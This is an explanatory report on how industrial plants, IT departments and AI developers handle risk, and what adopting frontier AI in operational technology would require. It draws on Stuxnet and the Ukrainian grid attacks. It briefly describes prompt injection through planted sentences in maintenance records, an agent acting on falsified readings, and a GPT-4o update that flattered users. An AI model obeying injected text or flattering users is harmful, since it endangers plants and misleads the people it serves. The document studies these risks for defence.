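# What safety-first industries would have to change to use frontier AI

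## How industrial plants, IT departments and AI developers handle risk

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the breakers of a power grid. Information technology (IT) handles data. OT once had little in common with IT because it ran on specialised machines that were isolated from other networks. Plants then began to adopt standard computers, operating systems and network connections, which were cheap and let the business side see what the plant was doing. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, says this gave OT new capabilities but left it much less isolated from the outside world.

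Frontier AI may be the next such import. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them, which are programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions. Plant owners hope it will cut costs and help staff make decisions, but it comes from companies with a different risk posture. An organisation's risk posture is its settled choice of which risks it accepts, which it refuses and what evidence it asks for.

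In a plant, safety means protecting people, equipment and the environment from physical harm, while security means protecting systems and data from deliberate interference. AI developers mostly use "safety" for a model's behaviour, such as whether it gives dangerous advice, deceives its users or helps criminals. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies, which specifies that "safety" on its own always means physical safety. The word has that meaning from here on unless the text says otherwise.

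### A control loop and the layers around it

The operators of a tank that supplies a small town with water might want to keep its level at 3 metres. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or breakers in a fixed, repeated cycle. The PLC compares the reading with the target, which engineers call the set point, and adjusts the inlet valve. If its rule is to open the valve by 10 per cent for every 10 centimetres of shortfall, the valve is 40 per cent open at 2.6 metres and gradually closes as the water rises.

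This is a closed loop because the sensor measures the valve's effect on the level, and that measurement changes the next command. Under the simple rule, the valve stays open only while the level is below 3 metres, so if the town's consumption requires a valve opening of 20 per cent, the level settles at 2.8 metres. To correct this, real controllers usually add a term that grows for as long as the error persists. The logic is still short enough for an engineer to read and test line by line.

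Operators monitor and control equipment from a control room using SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which sits above the PLC. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre collects readings from remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds and can send back new set points. The operator sees this on a screen called the human-machine interface. The PLC keeps running the valve by itself between messages from the control room. Refineries and power stations, where everything is on one site, mostly use a distributed control system instead.

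Now suppose the level sensor sticks at 2.6 metres. The PLC holds the valve at 40 per cent while the tank overfills, and the operator's screen shows an ordinary reading. Plants with serious hazards guard against such faults with a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when normal control fails. Here, a second sensor near the tank's rim would close a second valve. If both systems relied on the same sensor, one stuck float would disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. NIST notes that plants historically kept the safety system physically separate from everything else. Some newer designs let it exchange data with the control system, but it must still meet the international standard IEC 61511. A related standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL), which limit how often a safety function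 may fail.

A plant's operating envelope is the range of temperatures, pressures, speeds or other values within which operators may run it. Its fallback is the simpler automatic or manual mode it returns to when staff cannot trust a control system. NIST advises owners to design systems that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to fully manual operation.

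Engineers commonly sort the equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. The table shows each level and the uses of AI that CISA and ASD's ACSC list for it, with the waterworks as an example.

| Level | What sits there | At the waterworks | AI uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Level sensor, inlet valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies |
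| 2 | SCADA, operators' screens | Control-room screen | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide monitoring and stored readings | Years of level and flow records | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, planning, email | Language models and agents for office work; threat detection |

The levels matter for security because they determine which machines may communicate. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so a computer at level 4 has no direct path to anything at level 2 or below. A stricter alternative is a gateway that passes data in only one direction. A language model on the business network can then analyse exported readings but cannot control the valve. An agent allowed to change a set point would need a downward connection of the kind these boundaries are designed to block.

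### The three cultures compared

The OT and IT columns below draw mainly on NIST. The third column describes the general practice of large AI developers, which is less uniform and less well documented.

| | Industrial plants (OT) | IT departments | AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First priority | Human safety, then the process | Confidentiality and integrity of data | A capable, useful model, with limits on harmful behaviour |
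| Typical lifetime | 10 to 15 years, sometimes over 20 | 3 to 5 years | Months to a few years per model |
| Software changes | After long testing, in planned outages | Promptly, often automatically | Several times a year, centrally |
| What counts as proof | Exhaustive tests before use; for critical functions, a safety case | Tests, plus some trial and error in use | Benchmark scores, expert trials, reactions of users |
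| After a failure | Safe state or manual operation, then repair | Reboot, restore, patch | Roll back or retrain |
| Who may stop the system | Any worker who sees danger; the safety system automatically | Administrators | The developer, for all customers at once; each customer for itself |
| What "safety" means | No physical harm | Seldom a separate goal | Acceptable behaviour of the model |

The long life of industrial equipment explains much of the rest of how plants handle risk. A fifteen-year-old controller may lack the memory for encryption or event logs, and its operating system may no longer receive security patches. The owner often depends on a single vendor, who may refuse support if anyone installs unapproved outside software. A plant that attached a language model to such equipment would have to plan for many generations of the model during one controller's life.

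Plants also have reasons to make changes slowly. Before anyone alters equipment, software or procedure, a plant requires formal review, testing and approval, a process called management of change. According to NIST, both the vendor and the plant should test an update thoroughly, and the owner schedules the outage days or weeks ahead. *Understanding Operational Technology Personnel's Mindsets and Their Effect on Cybersecurity Perceptions*, a 2024 study by Evripidou and Watson based on interviews with people who secure such plants, describes maintenance windows fixed months or years in advance. In critical systems, a security update can also oblige the owner to renew the safety case, which often needs a regulator's approval. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. One consultant described IT security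 chiefs who see a plant's list of vulnerabilities and want to fix them all at once, although the plant may be unable to patch a given device for five years.

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it handled a faulty update in spring 2025. The company had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, in about a year. The version released on 25 April flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Before the launch, automated evaluations had looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update, then began to withdraw it three days later. The company now says it will let such misgivings block a launch even when the measurements look good.

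This is one episode with a consumer chatbot, and three days is a fast repair in any industry. The repair worked because the harm was mostly limited to conversations. At a waterworks, a rollback would restore the software but would not undo the harm to people who had already drunk unsafe water.

The testers' position is also where the two cultures differ most. In plants with a developed safety culture, anyone who thinks a job is unsafe may stop it without fear of punishment. A water company's security chief told Evripidou and Watson that this is true even if stopping delays a project or interrupts service. The worker needs no statistics to justify stopping, whereas at OpenAI in April 2025 the burden of proof was on the people with doubts.

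It is less clear who is responsible when AI fails than when a valve does. If a developer hosts a model, an engineering firm connects it to a plant and an operator follows its bad advice, the three parties each hold part of the evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities about incidents with AI systems, which it calls "super intelligence". NIST lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as topics for future work.

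### Why "availability first" is imprecise

People who move between IT and operational technology (OT) often simplify the difference by saying that IT protects secrets and OT puts availability first. There is some truth in this. An energy company's security chief told Evripidou and Watson that on the operational side "it's all about the availability". A consultant described a power company whose contracts imposed heavy fines if uptime fell below 99.9999 per cent. That allows about 32 seconds of outage a year, and the company's engineers didn't want any security product that might cause downtime.

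NIST nevertheless ranks safety above availability. Its summary treats safety as the overriding concern and puts integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality. A later chapter gives the order as safety, availability, integrity, confidentiality.

The order matters because a safety system often works by stopping things. When the second sensor closes the tank's inlet, the waterworks gives up supply to prevent a flood. If a faulty pump put too much chlorine into the water, the operators would have to cut off the town, but a rule that literally put availability first would require them to keep the water flowing.

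But stopping a plant is not always safe. A town without water cannot fight fires, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. NIST describes a scenario in which a power company loses the radio link to its equipment, a large generator goes offline, a substation fails and the blackout spreads to refineries and water treatment. For people who depend on the supply, availability is part of safety. Engineers therefore have to work out the safe state for each process in advance, and for some processes that means continuing to run at reduced output.

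The same ranking limits what security staff may do. NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. An office system can lock out a user after a few wrong passwords, but locking out a control-room operator during an emergency would be dangerous. Plant staff sometimes share passwords or write them down to avoid this, although doing so weakens security.

A buyer who is promised higher uptime from an AI tool therefore still needs to know whether the tool would ever delay a necessary shutdown and how often it would cause a needless one. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI can stop production, distract operators and lead them into further mistakes.

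### What shapes plant staff's attitudes to security

Evripidou and Watson, both at University College London, presented their study at EuroUSEC 2024, a European conference on how people use security technology. They held 72 semi-structured interviews with people from 49 organisations. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, industry events and introductions from earlier participants. They coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. The participants included 33 consultants, ten OT managers and five regulators, and at least 45 had considerable experience in engineering or automation.

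One of three influences on plant staff is the priority companies give to safety and uninterrupted service, which they reinforce with performance targets and sometimes bonuses. Companies built up the priority of safety over decades through training, reporting and support from management. A trainer who had investigated fatal explosions recalled people saying afterwards that such a thing had "never happened before", and now hears the same about cyberattacks.

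Automation has also left control rooms with fewer operators, less experience and more work for those who remain. These operators have no time to learn about security. They may also struggle to take over when the automation fails, which matters for any plan that relies on manual operation as the fallback for AI.

The last influence is the career path. Many operators and technicians enter through apprenticeships and engineers through a degree, and neither route has usually covered security. They then stay for decades and rise to jobs where they approve or reject security spending.

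This background leads to three mistaken beliefs that Evripidou and Watson heard about repeatedly: that the plant has no connection to the internet, that its equipment is too obscure for attackers to understand, and that nobody would bother to attack it. A railway consultant reported being told "we are the railway, we are not a nuclear power plant". Recent events contradict the first and third beliefs. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports cyberattacks against hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been online, and some had default passwords or none.

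Plant engineers have prejudices about IT staff too. An automation manager from the oil industry said that every cable in the engineers' cabinets was labelled, while the door of an IT cabinet would not close over the tangled cables. He concluded, half in jest, that IT people are amateurs. Safety engineers also estimate risk numerically, while security staff mostly rate it in words, which makes security staff look less rigorous to the engineers. An AI supplier that presents average benchmark scores can expect a similar reaction.

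The study has a large gap, which its authors acknowledge, in that they did not interview current plant staff as such. Its account of operators comes from people whose job is to change operators' habits. More than half of the participants were consultants or worked for firms that sell security products, which gave them some commercial reason to see their clients as complacent. Many participants had engineering backgrounds, which partly offsets this. Most worked in the UK, and the analysis treats operators, technicians and design engineers as one group. The study is good evidence of the arguments that security staff encounter, but weaker evidence of how common each belief is. It covered security and did not ask about AI.

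### What frontier AI adds to the models plants already use

Plants have long used computer models. To forecast tomorrow's demand for water, an engineer might use the formula D = a + bT + cW, where D is demand in cubic metres, T is the expected temperature, and W is 1 at weekends and 0 on other days. The engineer estimates a, b and c from past records, each with a margin of error. The engineer can see that each extra degree adds b cubic metres of demand and judge whether that is plausible. If the records contain no day above 32 degrees, it is clear that the formula's forecasts for hotter days are guesswork.

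Machine learning replaces the short formula with a model that learns complicated relationships from the data. The model can be more accurate but is harder to explain. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn of drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions move away from those in the training data. Both problems predate frontier AI. Even the short formula drifts if a brewery opens in the town, but the engineer can find which number is wrong.

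A language model's output is harder to check than a demand forecast. A forecast is a single number, so a PLC can reject it if it falls outside the operating envelope. A language model produces a paragraph, code or a ten-step plan, and no simple upper and lower limits separate good plans from bad ones. The model may also state something false in fluent, plausible prose. An operator would question a forecast of minus 40 cubic metres, but has no equally quick way to check a well-written diagnosis.

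Developers also usually build in randomness, so the same question can get different answers. This conflicts with an engineering tradition in which a test shows what the equipment will do next time. Users can often turn off most of the randomness, but a slight change of wording may still change the answer, and a model that answers consistently can give the same wrong answer every time.

Accepting text as input also gives attackers a new way to interfere. The demand formula treats every input as a quantity, but a language model that reads maintenance records may treat a sentence in one of them as an instruction. An attacker can insert such a sentence, which is called prompt injection. If the model only drafts a report, the damage is limited to a bad report, but an agent can act on the inserted instruction, within the permissions the plant has given it.

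Finally, the formula stays as the engineer left it, even for ten years. Unless the contract fixes the version, a developer can change a model it hosts without any action by the plant, bypassing the plant's management-of-change process.

US guidance on OT is only now starting to address these differences. In January 2026, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded advice on AI and machine learning for the next edition of its OT security handbook. NIST published the draft of that edition, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), on 21 September and accepted comments until 30 November. The additions listed in the announcement include water systems, cloud connections and network monitoring, but not AI.

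## Stuxnet: a controller that showed operators false readings

Stuxnet is malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz from about 2007 until researchers discovered it in 2010. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers wanted to wear out the plant's centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Staff at industrial plants habitually trust their instruments and assume attackers can't reach a plant with no internet connection, and the case tests both habits.

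### How the malware reached an isolated plant

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, which many plant staff wrongly believe is true of their own. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) therefore concluded in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the malware would have needed to travel on a removable drive.

This was possible because engineers program industrial controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. The earliest known version, which McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed for the security company Symantec in *Stuxnet 0.5*, was in circulation by November 2007. It spread only through the project files that engineers load onto these computers. Versions from 2009 onwards also copied themselves across local networks and onto USB sticks. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* traces 12,000 infections back to five organisations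 with a presence in Iran. Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist, thinks Stuxnet got in through contractors. He argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that their security was weaker than the plant's and that guards let their laptops and USB sticks through.

Accounts differ on who brought in the first copy. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) describes an Iranian engineer, recruited by Dutch intelligence, who carried it in on a USB stick around September 2007. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named a Dutch engineer instead, and one of its sources said the malware was on a water pump he installed. Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware...* In both accounts, someone with authorized access took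 it inside.

A plant can run an AI model on its own premises with no outside connection, which blocks attackers who can't get a file into the plant. But the model still needs updates, which someone has to bring in on a laptop or disk. Stuxnet got into Natanz on a device carried in this way.

### The valve attack and the replay

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. The design was old and the rotors often broke, so Iran built a protection system that let a cascade keep running despite failures. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the pipes and staff replaced it. If too many valves in one part of the cascade closed, pressure rose and an exhaust valve released the excess gas.

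The first version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. Langner and McDonald and colleagues reconstructed the sequence from the code:

1. The malicious code placed itself between the controller's own program and the signals from sensors and valves. At first it passed every signal on unchanged.
2. It waited, for about 30 days, until the plant had settled into steady operation.
3. It recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds.
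4. It played the recording to the controller's program in a loop. The program kept calculating from the old readings, and the control-room screens and software alarms received them too.
5. Meanwhile it closed valves on most of the centrifuges in six cascades. Gas continued to flow in but could not get out, so the pressure rose. The legitimate program's commands to the valves no longer had any effect.
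6. After about two hours at most, it restored the real signals and began to wait again.

In the waterworks example, the faulty level sensor stuck at one value, which an attentive operator might find odd. A recording of earlier readings is harder to spot because the numbers fluctuate as live ones do.

The exhaust valves at Natanz had their own small pressure controllers, which were a possible obstacle to the attack. But the main controller had a data link to these devices, so whoever held it could falsify their readings as well. Langner tentatively suggests that the attack changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that every pressure registered as normal.

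The evidence for the replay is good. Langner published the finding in November 2010, and Langner (2011) reported that Symantec had since verified it. The copy of the attack code Symantec had then was unfinished and could not have run. The older version that McDonald and colleagues later analysed contained the working attack, though they could not tell whether it had succeeded.

### The speed attack

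The versions released from 2009 changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. According to Symantec, the code first monitored the motors for about 13 days. It then set their frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, up from the normal level of about 1,064 hertz. About 27 days later, it set the frequency to 2 hertz and then back up, which took 50 minutes. After another 27 days, the cycle began again.

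At 1,410 hertz, the rotor's wall moves at 443 metres a second. Albright and colleagues put the limit for its aluminium tube at 440 to 450 metres a second, but they doubted that the motors could reach 1,410 hertz in 15 minutes. A rotor can also break at lower speeds, because it vibrates strongly when it passes through certain critical speeds as it speeds up or slows down.

Symantec and Langner disagree about what operators saw in the control room. Symantec found that Stuxnet recorded the normal frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner says that only the valve attack used a replay. In his account, the speed attack suspended the controller's program, so the speed values in its memory stopped updating. Centrifuges normally run at constant speed, so a frozen number looked right. He is also unsure whether Natanz used the monitoring software to track speed. On either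 account, a screen that took its figures from the infected controller would have shown a normal speed.

### Why a mechanical fault was the obvious explanation

Iran has said little about what its engineers thought, so any account of their reasoning is partly inference. They had good reason to suspect the centrifuges themselves. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges failed in a normal year. At the 10 per cent rate, the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak would have had more than two failures a day if all had been running. The screens marked each isolated centrifuge with a grey dot, and some of these dots are visible even in official press photographs from 2008.

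The attackers also seem to have limited the damage on purpose. Langner argues that the valve attack put extra stress on the rotors so that they would break early, often well after the attack had ended. An engineer who inspected the controller's program would have seen only the clean copy that Stuxnet displayed, which left bad parts and poor assembly as the remaining explanations for the failures.

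Outside experts who had the IAEA's figures considered the same explanations. Albright and colleagues thought one section of the plant, module A26, might have contained badly made centrifuges, but they doubted it, mainly because bad manufacturing didn't explain why the machines had taken so long to fail.

### How many centrifuges Iran lost

The usual estimate, that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group. They inferred it from IAEA inspection reports, which showed that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in module A26 by early 2010. At the normal breakage rate of 10 per cent a year, the whole plant would have lost only a little over 200 centrifuges in three months, so something unusual had happened. The reports don't identify the cause. The researchers could not confirm that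 Natanz used the type of motor drive that Stuxnet checked for, and uranium output rose over the same months.

Barzashka (2013) is more sceptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, she calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran on balance. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back two years, but concedes that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. A later report by the Institute, quoted in Dawn, found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. The attackers' intent is clear from the code, but the number of centrifuges they destroyed is still a guess.

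### What an AI model would have concluded

The infected controllers at Natanz sat at level 1 of the levels described earlier, and most of the AI uses that CISA and ASD's ACSC list are at higher levels. If Natanz had used an AI model at one of those higher levels to monitor the plant, the model would have received the same 21 seconds of pressure readings as the operators.

If a manager had asked a language model why so many centrifuges were breaking, the model would have seen records of steady pressure, correct speed and a long history of fragile rotors. A careful model would probably have blamed a bad batch of parts, and it could have cited failure dates and supplier records as evidence. An engineer who had begun to doubt the readings would then have had a persuasive reason to trust them again. An agent with permission to change settings might even have fed in more gas, because the readings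 showed normal pressure.

This problem differs from the plausible but wrong advice that language models sometimes give when their data is correct, because here the reasoning could be faultless. A more capable model would reason better from the same recording, but it still wouldn't know what the equipment was actually doing.

### An independent measurement

The missing fact has to come from a measurement that the controller cannot alter. Take the town's water tank again, with a floor area of 100 square metres. An attacker has almost shut the inlet valve and is replaying old readings, so the screen shows a steady level of 2.8 metres. The inlet and outlet pipes each have a mechanical meter with no cable to the PLC. A worker reads both at noon and again at two o'clock, and finds that 20 cubic metres have come in and 160 have gone out. The change in level must be

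Δh = (V_in − V_out) / A = (20 − 160) / 100 = −1.4 metres,

where V_in and V_out are the two volumes and A is the floor area. If each meter may be wrong by 2 per cent, the errors add up to at most 3.6 cubic metres, or about 4 centimetres of water. The screen shows no change at all. Either the level reading is false, or a meter has broken, or 140 cubic metres came in through a pipe nobody knows about. Someone should go and look at the tank, which at this rate will be empty in two hours.

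The calculation, called a mass balance, can miss small losses. With 80 cubic metres an hour flowing each way, the same 2 per cent errors could hide a loss of 3.2 cubic metres an hour. Measuring for longer doesn't help, because the possible error grows with the total. A patient attacker, like Stuxnet's makers, could keep the loss below that threshold.

At Natanz, a meter on the power cable might have served the same purpose. A rotor's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a rotor spinning at 1,410 hertz would hold about 75 per cent more energy than at 1,064 hertz. The power supply would have to deliver the difference. Langner thinks staff could also have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

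More sensors would not have helped if they had used the same wiring. Natanz already measured vibration, and Langner believes the attackers used those readings to decide when to stop. The calculations used to check readings may also need protection. In 2026 SecurityWeek reported the discovery of Fast16, malware from 2005 that tampered with high-precision calculation software. On an infected computer, a mass balance could appear correct while the tank was draining. An operator comparing two water meters could avoid this problem by using a pocket calculator.

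### Would a model notice the replay before people did?

There is a good case that software would have detected the attack. A 21-second recording repeats about 340 times in two hours, whereas the small fluctuations of real sensors practically never repeat exactly. A short program could find the loop within a minute or two, while a person watching the screen would probably miss it. Software could also find a 27-day cycle in the breakages by comparing their dates over many months. Some infected computers also queried the controllers every five seconds for data that had no legitimate purpose. Langner thinks anyone who had analysed this traffic thoroughly would have realised within hours that something was wrong.

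The advantage is smaller than it looks, though. Stuxnet recorded all the controller's inputs together, so the false readings agreed with one another, and a model that looked for contradictions among them would have found none. The speed attack produced constant values, as normal operation does. Finding the loop doesn't require frontier AI, and a later attacker could avoid such obvious repetition. The breakage dates and network traffic were useful clues because they weren't part of the falsified readings, and a model without access to them would have been no better placed than the operators to detect the attack.

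Operators can also test whether a plant's readings are real. For example, they can move a valve slightly at a random moment and check that the pressure readings respond, which a simple recording would not do. Each test slightly disturbs the process.

Whether staff would act on a detector's warnings depends on how often those warnings were false. Symantec and Langner analyzed the malware but did not test detectors, so their work gives no false-alarm rate. A detector that checked the readings once a minute and gave a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would raise about 525 false alarms a year. The speed attack ran every 27 days, or 13 to 14 times a year, so even if the detector caught every run, only about one alarm in 40 would be real. At a rate of one in 100,000, there would be about five false alarms a year, which staff could investigate properly. But in a plant that nobody is attacking, every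 alarm is false, and staff may learn to ignore them.

A false alarm does little harm if it only sends a worker to read a meter, but a lot if it shuts down the plant. An AI model can therefore help staff decide when to check, if the plant has an independent meter and the staff know how to use it.

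## The Ukrainian grid attacks: recovery by hand

Operators who can't trust a control system need another way to run the plant. Ukrainian electricity companies had to manage without theirs after cyberattacks in December 2015 and December 2016, and both times they restored power within hours by operating equipment by hand. A third attack cut power in October 2022. Keeping people who can run a plant without computers is expensive and looks pointless in most years, but the Ukrainian companies needed them in both 2015 and 2016.

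A transmission network carries electricity over long distances at high voltage, and distribution companies deliver it to homes and businesses at lower voltages. Substations join the lines and contain circuit breakers, large switches that disconnect a line when they open. Operators normally open and close the breakers from a control room through SCADA.

### December 2015: breakers opened from the operators' own screens

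The attackers got into the business networks of three regional distribution companies months before the attack, probably through emails with infected attachments. They stole passwords and used the companies' remote-access connections to reach the control systems. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

*Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the afternoon of 23 December. Breakers began to open at one company at 3.30 p.m., at another a minute later and at the third at about 4 p.m. The attackers opened most of them by taking over the operators' computers. They had disabled the keyboards and mice, so the operators could only watch the cursor move from breaker to breaker. At 4.10 p.m. staff at one company disabled the administrator account the attackers were using, but the attackers switched to a second one. One company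 cut off remote access, but only in time to save a single substation. Eventually the operators took SCADA offline and sent technicians to the substations.

The attackers had also prepared to slow the recovery. The US government report *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (ICS-CERT, 2016) describes how the attackers wiped computers, changed passwords and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. At one company they cut the internal phone link to the substations. They also corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control room to the breakers, so badly that even the manufacturer couldn't repair them.

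About 225,000 customers lost power. ICS-CERT counts more than 50 affected substations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training company SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, gives at least 27 but suggests that the true number was higher. Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* gives 30, the number the power company around Kyiv reported for its own area alone.

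Published figures for the length of the outage differ too. The Kyiv company reported three hours. Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) gives less than four, while its later *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) gives six. Power probably returned at different times in different places, so the safest summary is "up to six hours", the wording Whitehead and colleagues use.

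Much of this account comes from interviews. The US team spoke to staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not examine the technical evidence. SANS's investigators, who had doubted the first reports of a cyberattack, saw malware samples and some technical data, and they rated the claim as confirmed.

### December 2016: an attempt to remove the grid's protection

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, an attack disconnected a transmission substation at Kyiv. Staff couldn't tell at first whether a machine had broken or they had been attacked again, but they had restored power by 1.05 a.m., according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017). Idaho National Laboratory puts the outage at an hour and a quarter and the lost load at 200 megawatts, compared with a little over 130 in the 2015 attack. It again credits the quick recovery to a switch to manual operation.

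This time the attackers used malware, known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, to send commands instead of moving a cursor by hand. The malware could find substation equipment on the network and command it in the equipment's own protocols. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* describes it as a framework that attackers could reuse against grids in other countries.

The malware also included a tool to attack protective relays. A relay measures the current in a line and opens the breaker when it detects a fault, before the fault can damage equipment or injure someone. SecurityWeek reported that the tool exploited a known weakness in Siemens relays. The attempt to disable the relays failed. Joe Slowik, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, later re-examined the attack and concluded that the blackout was only meant as preparation. According to Dragos' summary of his analysis, the attackers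 planned to disable protection last, which could have led to physical destruction.

If the tool had worked, engineers hurrying to restore power by hand could have reconnected lines without relay protection. A short circuit or overload might then have burned out a transformer. Slowik had to infer this aim from the tools and the order in which they were used, since the attack failed and left no damage to examine. Even so, engineers restoring power by hand need to check that the relays work before closing a breaker, a step that is easy to skip in a hurry.

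### October 2022: commands from the control software itself

*Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that the security company Mandiant investigated. Sandworm, a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence, had entered the victim's network by June 2022 and may have had access to its SCADA system for up to three months.

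On 10 October the group inserted a virtual disc into the server that ran the control software. The server was set to run such discs automatically. Files on the disc started a legitimate program in the control software that executes lists of commands. Mandiant couldn't recover the list but thinks it contained commands to open the substations' breakers. The owner was using an obsolete version of the software. The maker had disabled this way of issuing commands by default in 2014.

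The outage coincided with missile strikes on several Ukrainian cities, including the victim's. SC Media's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* reports that it lasted less than a day. Mandiant doesn't describe how staff restored power, so the case isn't evidence for or against manual recovery. It does suggest a limit, because sending crews out by road is much harder under missile fire.

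### Why switching by hand worked

To restore a line manually, a crew drives to the substation and puts the breaker under local control so that remote commands no longer affect it. They check that the line is safe to energise, then close the breaker when the dispatcher tells them to. This was possible in 2015 because the attackers had damaged computers and communications but left the breakers intact.

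ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for a control system that attackers had turned against them. They recovered quickly because their staff were used to operating the network by hand. The investigators added that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation, so it would need a detailed plan.

Older switchgear may have helped, since technicians can often operate it with a lever or a button wired directly to the breaker. However, ICS-CERT credits the staff's experience, and the companies were not especially behind in technology. SANS and E-ISAC think they were attractive targets because they had automated so many breakers. The attackers also wiped the computer behind a local control screen in at least one piece of substation equipment. In a newer substation where such a screen is the only practical way to operate the breaker, the same attack could leave a crew on site with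 no manual control.

Crews also need to know where to go. According to Whitehead and colleagues, the Kyiv company said the jammed call centre slowed its response because the company had no working screens and couldn't take customers' reports of outages. People who know the network can guess which substation feeds a neighbourhood without power. A company that has moved this knowledge into software may lose it when the software fails.

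The companies restored power long before they returned to normal operation. On 7 March 2016, 75 days after the attack, ICS-CERT reported that all three were still running "under constrained operations". Idaho National Laboratory says they still couldn't operate the affected breakers remotely more than two months after the attack.

### How automation erodes the skill to take over

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the emergencies, even though routine work is how they learn to handle emergencies. An experienced operator who spends several years only monitoring a process may lose the skill to run it.

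In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots for this kind of loss in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

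If plant staff are like pilots, technicians will remember how to close a breaker long after dispatchers have forgotten how to work out which one to close. The study was small, and pilots train under stricter rules than most plant operators, so this is only a plausible guess about power grids.

Conventional automation leaves much of the diagnosis to people. A PLC holds a tank at its set point, but the operator still has to work out why a pump keeps tripping. A language model that explains alarms and proposes the next step would take over that work too. Staff could then pass a test on operating valves by hand and still be unable to run the plant without the model. AI could also help preserve diagnostic skill by generating realistic faults for training, but only if the plant gives operators time to practise on them.

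### How long plants could run by hand

In a SANS survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, cites the figure, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

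The article doesn't give the number of respondents, their industries or the wording of the question, so the figure is only a rough indication. It may come from the annual industrial security survey that SANS (2026) scheduled for presentation on 10 November, a week before the coalition published. A water company that could supply nine customers in ten might have answered no because of the word "fully". But people who have never tried to run a plant by hand may overestimate how long they could keep it going.

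The 2015 blackout ended well within 48 hours, but the companies then operated under constraints for at least 75 days. Long recoveries are not unusual. In its 2025 survey, SANS found that almost 20 per cent of facilities needed more than a month to recover fully from an incident.

### What a tested fallback requires

The number of crews determines how fast a company can recover. Idaho National Laboratory's 2020 study includes a fictional utility that has cut its line crews to save money and needs at least three hours for each visit to a substation. If N substations need a visit, C crews are available and each visit takes t hours, the last customers wait about

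T = t × N / C.

If each of 50 substations needs a three-hour visit, 25 crews can finish in 6 hours, while 5 crews need 30. A long disruption takes more people. Keeping one person at each substation around the clock would mean covering 168 hours a week per site. At 40 hours per person, that would take 4.2 people per substation, or 210 in all, not counting cover for illness and holidays.

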